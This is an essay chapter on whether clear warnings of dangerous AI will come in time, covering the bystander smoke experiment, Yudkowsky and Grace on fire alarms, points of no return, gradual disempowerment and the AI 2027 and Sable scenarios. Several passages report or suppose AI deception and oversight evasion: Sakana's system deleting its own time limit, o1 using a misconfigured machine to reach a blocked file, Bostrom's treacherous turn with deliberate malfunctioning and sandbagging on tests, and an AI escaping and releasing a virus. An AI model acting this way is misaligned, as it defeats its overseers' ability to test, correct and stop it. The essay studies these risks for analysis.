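The argument starts from a psychology experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968). Students filled in a questionnaire in a small room while smoke came in through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors told to ignore it, and only one of the ten reported it. The other nine coughed, waved the smoke away and went on with the questionnaire.

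The psychologists also tried groups of three real participants. If each of them had been as likely to respond as a person alone, somebody would have reported the smoke in

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

of the groups. In fact somebody did in three groups out of eight. A textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, adds that people alone noticed the smoke in about 5 seconds, whereas groups took more than 20. The samples were small. With ten people, a result of 10% is compatible with a true rate as high as about 45%, but that is still well below 75%.

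Yudkowsky thinks the students were uneasy but didn't want to look frightened. Each tried to seem calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw only calm faces. A fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and so on. He notes that an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. He believes people leave anyway because they know nobody will think them foolish.

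The students gave a different explanation, which Katja Grace (2021), who surveys AI researchers about the future, quotes in a reply to Yudkowsky. They said they had decided the smoke didn't come from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a truth gas to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

They may have been fooling themselves, but embarrassment alone is a poor explanation for sitting in thick smoke. Let *p* be the chance a person gives to a fire, *L* the harm from staying if there is one, *r* the chance that the others would think leaving was silly, and *E* the embarrassment. Ignoring other costs, the person should leave if

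p × L > r × E.

Suppose being caught in a fire is 1,000 times as bad as looking foolish. Then even someone certain to look foolish by leaving should leave if they think the chance of a fire is above 1 in 1,000. Either the students were very bad at weighing the risk of fire against embarrassment, or the calm people around them had changed what they believed. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people heard what sounded like an epileptic fit in another room. They were less likely to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though nobody could see and judge them.

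If people keep quiet about AI only because they are embarrassed to seem worried, a public signal that it is acceptable to worry would be enough, but if they have misread the warning signs, somebody also has to persuade them that the danger is real.

Later research suggests that the smoke experiment was an extreme case. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would lower the smoke experiment's 75% response rate among people alone to roughly 63%, rather than the 10% it reported. The effect was also weaker in dangerous situations, perhaps because people recognise those as emergencies faster and more clearly. That is encouraging for obvious dangers, but Yudkowsky's complaint is that AI may not look dangerous.

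### Fifty years away

In 2017, people often said that AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on its risks. Yudkowsky answered with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship and knew it would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Those who prefer to wait also need a way to tell when to start, and Yudkowsky doubted that even the best-placed experts have one.

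In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he led the team that produced the first one. People with average knowledge are less able to predict a breakthrough than Wright and Fermi were, because its date depends on what the best-informed team knows. While Fermi's reactor was running, a physicist outside the project could honestly have said that nuclear energy was decades away.

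Two striking anecdotes don't show how often experts are wrong, and Yudkowsky didn't say they always are. People also called flight decades away when it was. His point is that the words carry little information because experts use them in both situations. Suppose 90% of experts say "decades away" when a technology is thirty years off, and 80% still say it when it is two years off. Somebody who starts at even odds between the two and hears it from one expert should raise the chance of the distant date only to

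0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

Fermi's estimate also left a 10% chance that a chain reaction was possible. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, Fermi called this a remote possibility, and their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. For Rabi, the existing estimate was enough reason to investigate, without a better forecast.

Yudkowsky suspected that AI researchers judged the distance to AGI by how hard their own work felt. His rule of thumb, from an informal Twitter poll, was that one graduate student could do in a week what the entire field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But companies pay leading researchers to work on whatever is still hard, so their jobs would never start to feel easy as AGI approached.

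At a conference, he asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything and a high score on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60% on the schemas, and the prediction was that they would not reach 80 or 90%. Soon afterwards, a new method scored about 70%.

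A survey that Grace helped to run also supported his argument. Researchers who had presented at two leading conferences in 2015 thought machines had an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others in the survey were asked about every *occupation* instead, and their figure was 121 years. This second group had first estimated dates for several individual jobs, so they may have given a later final date to be consistent. Even so, a forecast that changes by 77 years when the question is reworded is not much use for deciding when to start preparing.

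### Why people can dispute every sign

AI's early successes are also likely to mislead. Nobody knows in advance how hard a task is, so the first impressive tasks that a computer manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, Yudkowsky writes, people learned mostly about chess and only a little about progress towards AGI. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the best Go players in 2016, used more general methods and worried him more. But anyone could argue that Go was also just easier than expected. He would have needed statistics from a thousand Earths to know that a victory at Go comes ten years before AGI.

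He also imagined the last years before AGI, while warning that there might be hardly any sign of it outside a secret project. In his scenario, some people would say AGI was ten or fifteen years away. The heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles about the folly of worrying, and sceptics would point out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. Any public panic would be a coincidence, focused on trivial dangers and "set off by a Hollywood movie".

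He proposed a test for readers who felt too uncertain to act. They would imagine that everyone on Earth, themselves included, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, their uncertainty was mostly about other people.

### People who ignore fire alarms

Grace agreed "forcefully" with about half of the essay but thought Yudkowsky was wrong about fire alarms, including real ones in buildings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people whose companions were calm stayed in their seats even though a smoke alarm was also ringing. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do and left quickly once a warden in a vest did.

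She also describes the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester. Ten people died, all in the restaurant, while everyone else got out of the eight-floor building. An evacuation expert said that diners could see and smell the smoke and hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish the meals they had paid for. Grace treats this case cautiously because the alarm may have come too late for some of the diners.

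She suspects that real alarms work in several ways. They wake people up and make an unbearable noise. In a school or dormitory, someone in authority has already decided that everyone must leave when the alarm sounds, so going outside doesn't make anyone look frightened. An alarm also gives nervous people something to point to besides their own nerves. None of these effects requires common knowledge, and most can be stronger or weaker. For somebody worried about AI, "have you seen GPT-3 though?" was already easier to say in 2021 than "I have a bad feeling about this".

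Grace thinks concern usually grows in small steps. One person asks whether anybody else can smell something, another sniffs and says maybe, and a third gets up to look. The concern dies down if people only joke about the first remark, but if somebody takes it seriously, the next person risks less by agreeing. Groups that work this way are probably slower and calmer than they should be, but they are not paralysed. She therefore rejects the argument that because "there will never be an alarm", people should "act as if it were ringing". She would rather they kept looking at the evidence and corrected for the pressure to look relaxed.

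But small steps can easily stall, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose ten people are sitting in a smoky room. One will leave without any encouragement, another will leave once one person has gone, another once two have gone, and so on. All ten get out. If the person who needed to see one other leave instead needs to see two, the first person leaves and the other nine stay, even though a survey of how worried people are would barely distinguish the two groups.

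### Ozone and DNA

Most of the dangers people worry about never had an alarm, and Grace thinks people have acted anyway. One of her examples is the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974, before anyone had seen it happen, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the layer. The closest thing to an alarm that Grace found was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which concluded that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis. Several countries then restricted CFCs. She compares this to one person who smells smoke, goes to look for the fire and comes back to tell some friends.

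The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The ban was a success for those who wanted to act while the evidence was still disputed. But the strictest measures came after the report. A treaty in March 1985, two months before it, committed governments to little beyond research and cooperation. They agreed to binding cuts in 1987 and to a complete phase-out in 1990. The ozone layer can also recover over several decades, so governments could act in stages without losing their only chance to fix the problem.

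Grace's other good case is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. More scientists became worried. In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to pause some kinds of experiment, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. Some scientists opposed restrictions to the end. The process began with a few people's unease, without any accident.

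The biologists at Asilomar had a much easier job than anyone trying to pause AI would have. Their field was small and depended heavily on public grants, and a delay meant losing months rather than billions of dollars. The dangers also proved far smaller than many had feared. Asilomar therefore shows that experts can act together on an uncertain warning, but not that they can tell which uncertain warnings justify action.

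### What it costs to have no alarm

One can accept nearly all of this and still side with Yudkowsky. If alarms are rare, that may be the problem. Common knowledge takes work to create, and people seldom do that work for a danger they have never experienced. Some people recognised each of the following dangers early, but that wasn't enough to prevent harm. Covid spread around the world while governments argued about how seriously to take it. Emissions are still warming the planet. In 1986, managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* the morning after engineers advised against it because the cold might damage its seals.

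However, a list like this contains only failures, and people soon forget a danger that somebody quietly dealt with. Grace's list has a similar defect, because it could not include a risk that nobody worried about. To find out how often concern grows quickly enough, a researcher would have to select dangers by how they looked before anyone knew the outcome.

The two sides are closer than they seem, since Grace also wants alarms. She argues that people build them. Somebody could choose measurable thresholds for AI in advance, persuade the authorities to agree on what should happen at each one, and publish how close AI is to reaching them. Officials can write such rules years beforehand, and others can later follow them, without having to look frightened. Several AI companies have since adopted thresholds for dangerous capabilities, though they mostly judge for themselves whether a model has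 crossed one.

### Capable and dangerous

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about signs that AI is becoming *capable*, which are different from signs that it is *dangerous*. Someone can expect AI to do every job within ten years and still remain obedient, while someone else doesn't want current models running a power grid because they think the models are rather stupid. Thrillers rarely separate capability from danger, because the machine usually shows what it can do by attacking somebody.

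In his Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), Scott Alexander describes people explaining away both signs that AI is intelligent and signs that it is dangerous. Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for human in conversation, and later generations proposed chess and Winograd schemas. People stopped treating each test as proof of intelligence once a computer passed it. Alexander writes that in 2010 it was just as easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users, do things its creators didn't want, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, AI systems had done some version of all four.

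One of his examples is a system that the Japanese company Sakana built to do research by itself. Sakana gave it a time limit, and it edited its own code to remove the limit. But the programmer Jimmy Koppel pointed out that the software worked by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix. Deleting the limit is an obvious fix for an error that says time has run out.

Testers asked OpenAI's model o1 to hack into a protected file, but a mistake in the test setup had left the file out of reach. The model found a misconfigured part of the computer that it wasn't supposed to access, and used it to create a new test environment with the file inside. OpenAI called this benign but acknowledged that it had elements of power seeking.

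Alexander thinks the harmless explanations are mostly correct, which is what bothers him. He argues that anything a real AI does will have a cause and will seem mundane once people know it, so "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He put this too strongly, since OpenAI itself called one of the AI break-ins of 2026 a "warning shot". But the signs of danger may also become harder to see. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this is happening with the most advanced models.

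### Nine years later

Possible signs of capability have come quickly since 2017. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Three years earlier, the AI researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky, who was expecting surprises, had put it at 16% or more.

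On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI ran the headline *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the community that maintains the language certified it the next day, so nobody can reasonably dispute that it is correct. People can still dispute what it implies for work that no computer can check, or how much of the credit belongs to Alpöge, who guided the early stages. After two weeks, it is too early to tell whether the proof will change many minds, but it hasn't produced agreement on how near AGI is, let alone on what to do.

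Yudkowsky's main prediction has held so far, though some of the details haven't. AI now writes computer science papers and holds sensible conversations, the two things his imaginary sceptics were still waiting for. He expected that AI would not converse convincingly until it was practically AGI, but ChatGPT arrived in 2022 and people kept arguing about AGI.

He was also wrong about the heads of the AI laboratories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories of a one-sentence statement, alongside the prize-winning AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. By 2026, over a thousand employees of AI companies had gone further and signed the "Pacing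 the Frontier" letter.

The 2023 sentence was an attempt to sound the kind of alarm that Yudkowsky thought would never come. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. According to a commentary in *Statement on AI Extinction*, ChatGPT made it respectable to say that AI could be very capable, and the signatories made it respectable to say that it could cause extinction.

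Early in 2023 the White House press secretary laughed at a question about AI killing everyone, and by the end of May the government's research plan called for work on existential risk. The statement can't have prompted the plan, which came out a week earlier. People who heard the signatories learned that eminent scientists were worried, but the signatories gave no date and asked for no particular action.

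Opinion surveys fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's, up to a point. According to the Pew Research Center, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. The share was 52% by August 2023 and 50% in 2025. Concern grew without any agreed alarm, but it rose in one jump and then stayed about level for two years. In October 2026 AP-NORC titled a new poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. People who give that answer may be thinking of jobs, fake videos or electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence that the public expects AGI soon or fears extinction.

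Researchers' forecasts also remain inconsistent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from late 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release. They gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The gap between the two wordings had shrunk only from 77 years in an earlier survey to 69.

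After a real fire alarm, it is embarrassing to deny that there is a fire, so President Trump's public statements offer a simple test of whether common knowledge of AI's dangers exists. On 14 September 2026, he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. About seven weeks later, Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that he opposed any robust regulation, as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. He made all these statements before the Riemann proof, so that sign could not have influenced them.

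The president felt free to call the danger a hoax, so it was not common knowledge in his country that everyone took it seriously. But he shifted within two months without any single event forcing him to, and Grace says people usually change their minds this way. Yudkowsky had also claimed that until the end, nobody would be able to talk about AGI being close without fear of looking foolish. That claim was proved wrong years ago, at least among experts, and the heads of the leading companies now discuss the subject in public.

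Yudkowsky's boldest claim, that no alarm will sound before AGI is running, is harder to test. He can count any dispute over a sign as support for his claim, and people may well also dispute whether AGI has arrived. He would have been clearly wrong if, for example, the major governments had responded to ChatGPT by agreeing that AGI was less than ten years away and starting a programme already planned for that event. They did not, and no government had such a programme ready.

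## When the point of no return comes before the crisis

A warning is useless if it comes too late, even if everyone believes it. In 2020, people planning careers in reducing AI risk kept asking Daniel Kokotajlo when AI would take over, hoping to be useful before then. Kokotajlo thought the date that mattered was when people would lose the power to prevent a takeover, which could come earlier. Someone who expects a takeover in ten years may feel safe starting a six-year doctorate. But if people lose that power in year four, the student will finish two years too late, though still four years before the takeover.

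He gave three examples of how people could lose their influence before the milestones forecasters usually discuss, such as the world economy doubling in four years or somebody deploying AGI.

In one scenario, a company has built a superhuman AI and still keeps it isolated from the outside world. Nobody knows how to give such a system the goals they want it to have, a problem known as alignment. Rival developers will soon have their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Their AIs might take years to conquer the world, but people could oppose them only with another AI that had the same fault. A film could easily open while the first AI is still contained and the heroes are on their way.

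In another example, which doesn't require superhuman AI, many weaker systems spread through the economy, and their abilities grow faster than researchers can make them safe. People can see this happening, but the systems are so profitable that nobody can get enough political support to slow down. Those who are worried wish they had built a movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

Kokotajlo also imagined an AI that is good at persuasion and not much else. Political factions use it so heavily that public debate breaks down, and no government will take a warning about AI seriously. The people who worry about AI might also fall out with one another or stop thinking clearly.

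In these examples, the point of no return comes before any AI has attacked anyone, but some of the losses look more final than others. Nobody can recall an uncontrollable AI once a rival has released it, whereas political opposition sometimes fades. Tobacco companies were rich and well connected for decades, but many governments eventually restricted smoking. People who fail to slow down AI this year might not be able to tell whether they have suffered a setback or a permanent loss.

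### One date or a slow decline

The point of no return depends on what people can do, so a lone researcher may reach it years before a government that can close data centres. Kokotajlo allows for this by defining the date relative to a particular "we", the people trying to reduce the risk.

There may be no exact date. Kokotajlo mentions near the end of his essay that people might lose their influence over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. If so, any single date is an approximation, and it can be a rough one. Suppose people could cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points if they acted today, and that this figure shrinks by a tenth every year. They could still cut the risk by nearly five points after seven years, and by about one point after 22. Two people who agree about everything that happens could then put the point of no return in year seven or year 22,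 depending on whether they think influence stops being significant when half of it is gone or when nine-tenths is.

A single date also suggests that waiting does no harm until then. In this example, the first year of waiting loses a full percentage point and the 22nd loses about a tenth of one, so delay does the most harm when the danger looks furthest away.

Some losses of influence are sudden, however. A company that releases an AI able to copy itself across the internet may lose most of its influence in an afternoon. Kokotajlo's main advice, to stop planning around the day of the visible takeover, holds up even where the decline is slow.

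### An AI that waits

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the point of no return comes just after a safety test that went well. He imagines years in which AI drives trucks and flies military drones. After accidents, such as a drone firing on civilians, engineers make the systems smarter. Accidents become rarer, so people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. Then a research team builds a more general AI and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. It grows more cooperative as it grows more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has to explain a long record of false alarms, and large industries and many careers depend on going ahead, so the team lets the AI out.

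In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak because people could otherwise stop it. Once it is strong enough for resistance to fail, it acts on its own goals "without warning or provocation". People recognise the danger only after the point of no return because the AI waits until then to reveal it, so they cannot intervene in time however fast they react. Colossus, by comparison, starts making threats soon after it is activated.

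Bostrom suggests that an AI might even accept being shut down if it expected its makers to give the next system similar goals. It could deliberately malfunction in an interesting way, so that the engineers who examined it would draw a reassuring but false conclusion and trust its successor more.

In another version, even a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong during the tests, because the AI has nothing to hide yet. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. A year later, it is intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

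On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), the philosopher John Danaher points out that anyone who accepts this argument must also accept that no amount of testing can rule out the danger, because a dangerous AI could behave just like a safe one. Such an AI might even exist already. In a later post for IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher compared the treacherous turn to sceptical theism, the view that God may have reasons for allowing suffering that humans cannot understand. He argued that both ideas have a serious drawback, because people who accept them can learn less from what they observe.

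Danaher suspected that Bostrom would still let plenty of good behaviour count in an AI's favour. How much it should count depends on how well a dangerous AI can act. Say there is a 10% chance that an AI is dangerous. If a dangerous one failed each test a fifth of the time, 20 clean results would lower the figure to about 0.1%. If dangerous AIs never failed, it would stay at 10%. If half of them were clumsy and half were perfect actors, clean results would bring it down towards

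0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 5%,

and no further, however many tests the AI passed. So testing is worth doing, but people who want to get below 5% need a different sort of evidence, perhaps from examining the AI's internal workings.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in an article also called *Superintelligence*, complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky show that terrible outcomes are possible and then discuss them as if they were likely. He also thought that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because keeping lies consistent soon gets complicated. On that view, an AI with bad goals would start lying before it was good at lying, and people would catch it.

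An AI may never go through a stage of clumsy, easily spotted deception if people reward it for winning their approval. For example, a company could train a news feed to choose stories that readers rate as unbiased. The feed would learn which stories *seem* unbiased to each reader, and it would become steadily more manipulative without ever telling an obvious lie.

Experiments haven't yet settled whether AI systems would make treacherous turns without being trained to. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a failed attempt to make the behaviour arise naturally in simple AI agents, although the researchers could easily train it in on purpose. Those agents were far simpler than the systems Bostrom had in mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that current AI systems already have the building blocks, because they can deceive people, understand their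 own circumstances and plan. But having these abilities doesn't show that a system has a hidden goal.

### Losing control without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever planned to take it. Economies and governments work tolerably well for people, partly because people can vote and shop around, but mostly, they think, because these institutions can't run without people. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and police, and the soldiers and police might refuse an order.

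If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. Each step away from human control makes sense to whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them.

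The early stages could be pleasant, with a growing economy, less crime and better public services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. People might find only later that they can't afford land or energy because AI systems use both more profitably. Everyone would notice that, but a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers' labor, and automated police can stop a protest before it grows.

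Obvious remedies could make the problem worse. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, but they add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Paul Christiano had told a similar story six years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI to make people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. Police forces, for example, want less crime but measure complaints, and one way to reduce complaints is to suppress them. People would correct such failures until the systems became too complicated for them to understand. Christiano thought there might be no "discrete point" at which most people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would be getting richer,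 and educated people would have reasonable arguments on both sides.

The second part of Christiano's essay is closer to Bostrom's story. AI systems that seek influence make themselves useful for years, then stop cooperating during a war or natural disaster, when society can't recover from many of them failing together. In a quieter version, military leaders discover they have lost control when their automated forces ignore an order, and nobody could say when they lost it. Christiano also noted that people who were good at fixing small failures might never see a medium-sized one that might have persuaded them to do more.

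On the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared the process to hiring 100 billion employees and delegating the world's work to them. He said that by that stage people have no alternative to the system they have built, which could stop them from taking the work back.

### Would people let it happen?

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power, gives several reasons to doubt that working, well-aligned AI would leave *everyone* powerless. If machines do all the work, the income goes to their human owners, and governments can tax any wages that AIs earn. He accepts that a few people might end up with nearly all the power, but he can't see how the heads of governments and AI companies would lose theirs if their AIs did as they were told. Honest AI advisers would warn these leaders in advance, and there are few enough leaders to reach an agreement.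 Davidson guesses that this outcome is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is little comfort to most people, because someone with no shares, no job and no useful vote has passed their own point of no return whether power went to machines or to a few dozen executives.

Davidson's view that a gradual problem can wait matters more for the question of time. He expects people to understand the problem better as it develops and to have AI to help them, so he would rather spend today's effort on sudden takeovers. This is a fair point about a process that leaves people able to respond, but the paper is about people losing that ability.

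As an invented example, suppose people's influence falls steadily from 100% to nothing over 20 years, and a successful response takes five years at full influence but twice as long at half influence. People would have to start by year 10, when the response would take ten years and finish just as their influence ran out. If the response always took five years, they could start as late as year 15. They would therefore have to act while they still had at least half their influence, when the problem would be easiest to deny.

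Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually behaved. People also react to what they expect, not just to what has happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause major conflict before the AI arrives, a break he calls a social singularity.

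The history of the British monarchy supports both sides to some extent. A formal title can long outlast the power behind it. The government still collects taxes in the King's name, though he has no say in the rates. But the kings who lost the most power must have noticed, since Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 and his son James II fled the country in 1688.

People may also act in time but oppose the wrong thing. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought most would be badly directed and that any country that slowed down alone would fall behind. The objections therefore make it less likely that the slide would go unnoticed, but they don't show that people would stop it if they noticed.

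### Preparing for an unknown date

Characters in a ticking-clock plot hurry when little time is left. That rule can fail completely when nobody knows the deadline. Imagine a disaster with a constant hazard rate of 1% a day, so that on every day it hasn't yet happened, there is a 1% chance that it will. The average wait is

1 / 0.01 = 100 days.

After a quiet month or a quiet year, the average remaining wait is still 100 days, so a long quiet period doesn't mean the wait is nearly over.

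If a preparation takes 30 days and people begin at once, they finish before the disaster with probability

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%.

Every day of delay multiplies that chance by 0.99, so after 69 days it has fallen from 74% to 37%. People who plan to begin once they expect only 30 days to remain will never begin, because they always expect 100. Since the outlook is the same after every quiet day, any preparation that will be worth doing tomorrow is worth doing today. Waiting makes sense only if people expect to learn something or find an easier method.

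In practice nobody knows the hazard rate, so each quiet day is some evidence that it is low. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% a day. After 100 days without a disaster, the chance that it is the higher one falls from 50% to about 29%. A film clock makes people more nervous as it runs, but a long calm gives them a good reason to relax, unless the rate is rising.

With AI it probably is rising, because the systems keep getting more capable. If the danger grows with abilities that people can measure, the measurements work as a partial clock. Let the hazard rate start at 0.1% a day and double every 100 days, and let people choose a level at which they will start their 30-day preparation:

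| When they start | Hazard rate that day | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.1% | 97% |
| Day 100 | 0.2% | 85% |
| Day 300 | 0.8% | 39% |

People who wait for a reading of 0.8% do badly mainly because the disaster comes before day 300 about half the time. Even on day 300, the next month will most likely pass quietly, so the measurement never works as a countdown. The measurement does help people who decide beforehand to act on a low reading.

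One such measurement comes from the research group METR, which estimates how long a skilled person would need for the programming tasks that an AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that forecasters originally used these figures to estimate when the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. To track gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised and how complicated laws have become.

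These measures don't show where the point of no return is. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which people lose control as an open research question, and METR's figures measure an AI's capabilities without predicting how it will behave. An AI planning a treacherous turn might also do badly on tests on purpose, and the results would then understate its capabilities when accuracy mattered most.

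### A committee and a pandemic

Kokotajlo returned to the subject with four colleagues in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then its research. In autumn 2027, its staff find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival close behind.

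The story has two endings. In "race", the committee decides to continue, and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, after a boom. In "slowdown", the company investigates, confirms that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The scenario includes an alarm and just enough time for decisive action, but only a few people in one room can act. The public learns of the problem through a leak and has no vote. In the race ending, nearly three years pass between the decision and the deaths, but as in the three years in *Colossus*, it is already too late to intervene.

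The committee's freedom to pause depends on OpenBrain's lead. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), two strong American competitors are only a month behind the company, so it would lose that lead if it stopped for six weeks to examine its model.

The date in the title has not been a reliable deadline. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that Kokotajlo later decided it would take longer for AI to program autonomously. By the end of 2025, his middle estimate for that milestone was late 2029. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, which cut his expected wait from almost four years to a little over two. The next update brought the group's forecasts slightly closer again. He had good reason to revise his estimate as evidence came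 in, but nobody could use a forecast that changes this much the way film characters use a bomb's timer, to know how long they have left to act.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a scenario in which the public gets little warning. A company sets an AI called Sable to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a form that its makers can't read, and they notice nothing wrong. It escapes, earns money, recruits helpers and releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors take the pandemic for a medical emergency rather than a warning about AI, and they help Sable by giving AI more computers to look for cures.

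The end of the story requires machines that can do without people, and experts disagree about how far off those are. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could run its own mines, factories and power plants. Cotra, who calls this a requirement for full extinction, thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his middle estimate is fifty, because it is hard to make robots that are reliable and cheap to repair. Lee's timeline would delay extinction, but not necessarily the point of no return. He agrees that a decade or more before then, an AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

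Neither story is evidence that its events will happen. A long series of steps is unlikely to happen in full even if each step is likely, as with Hunt's plan in *The Final Reckoning*. *AI 2027* aims for "predictive accuracy" but says it shows one of many possible futures. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how events will unfold. They compare themselves to someone watching a beginner play a top chess program, who can predict the winner but not the moves.

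The evidence for *AI 2027* comes largely from trends in computing power and AI abilities. Those trends help predict when an Agent-4 might exist, but they don't show that its makers would catch it in time. They would catch it only if Goertzel is at least partly right and a misaligned AI makes mistakes while people can still switch it off. The case for Sable is that training gives an AI goals nobody chose, that a capable AI would see the advantage of hiding them, and that people would lose to something much more intelligent than they are. Someone could accept all this and still doubt that the AI would hide its goals perfectly from the beginning.

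Yudkowsky and Soares don't strictly need it to. Suppose developers catch nine out of ten attempts to escape, and after each one they fix the immediate fault and carry on. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If they stopped for good the first time they caught one, the AI would have to escape before it was caught, and the chance of that would be about 10%.

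## Whether a warning leads to action in time

An AI that keeps trying to escape is far more dangerous if its developers fix each fault and carry on than if they stop the first time they catch it trying. Their choice depends on how people respond to a warning shot, a limited AI incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. Until 2026, people mostly had to base their arguments about that response on other kinds of disaster.

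### Covid and the millennium bug

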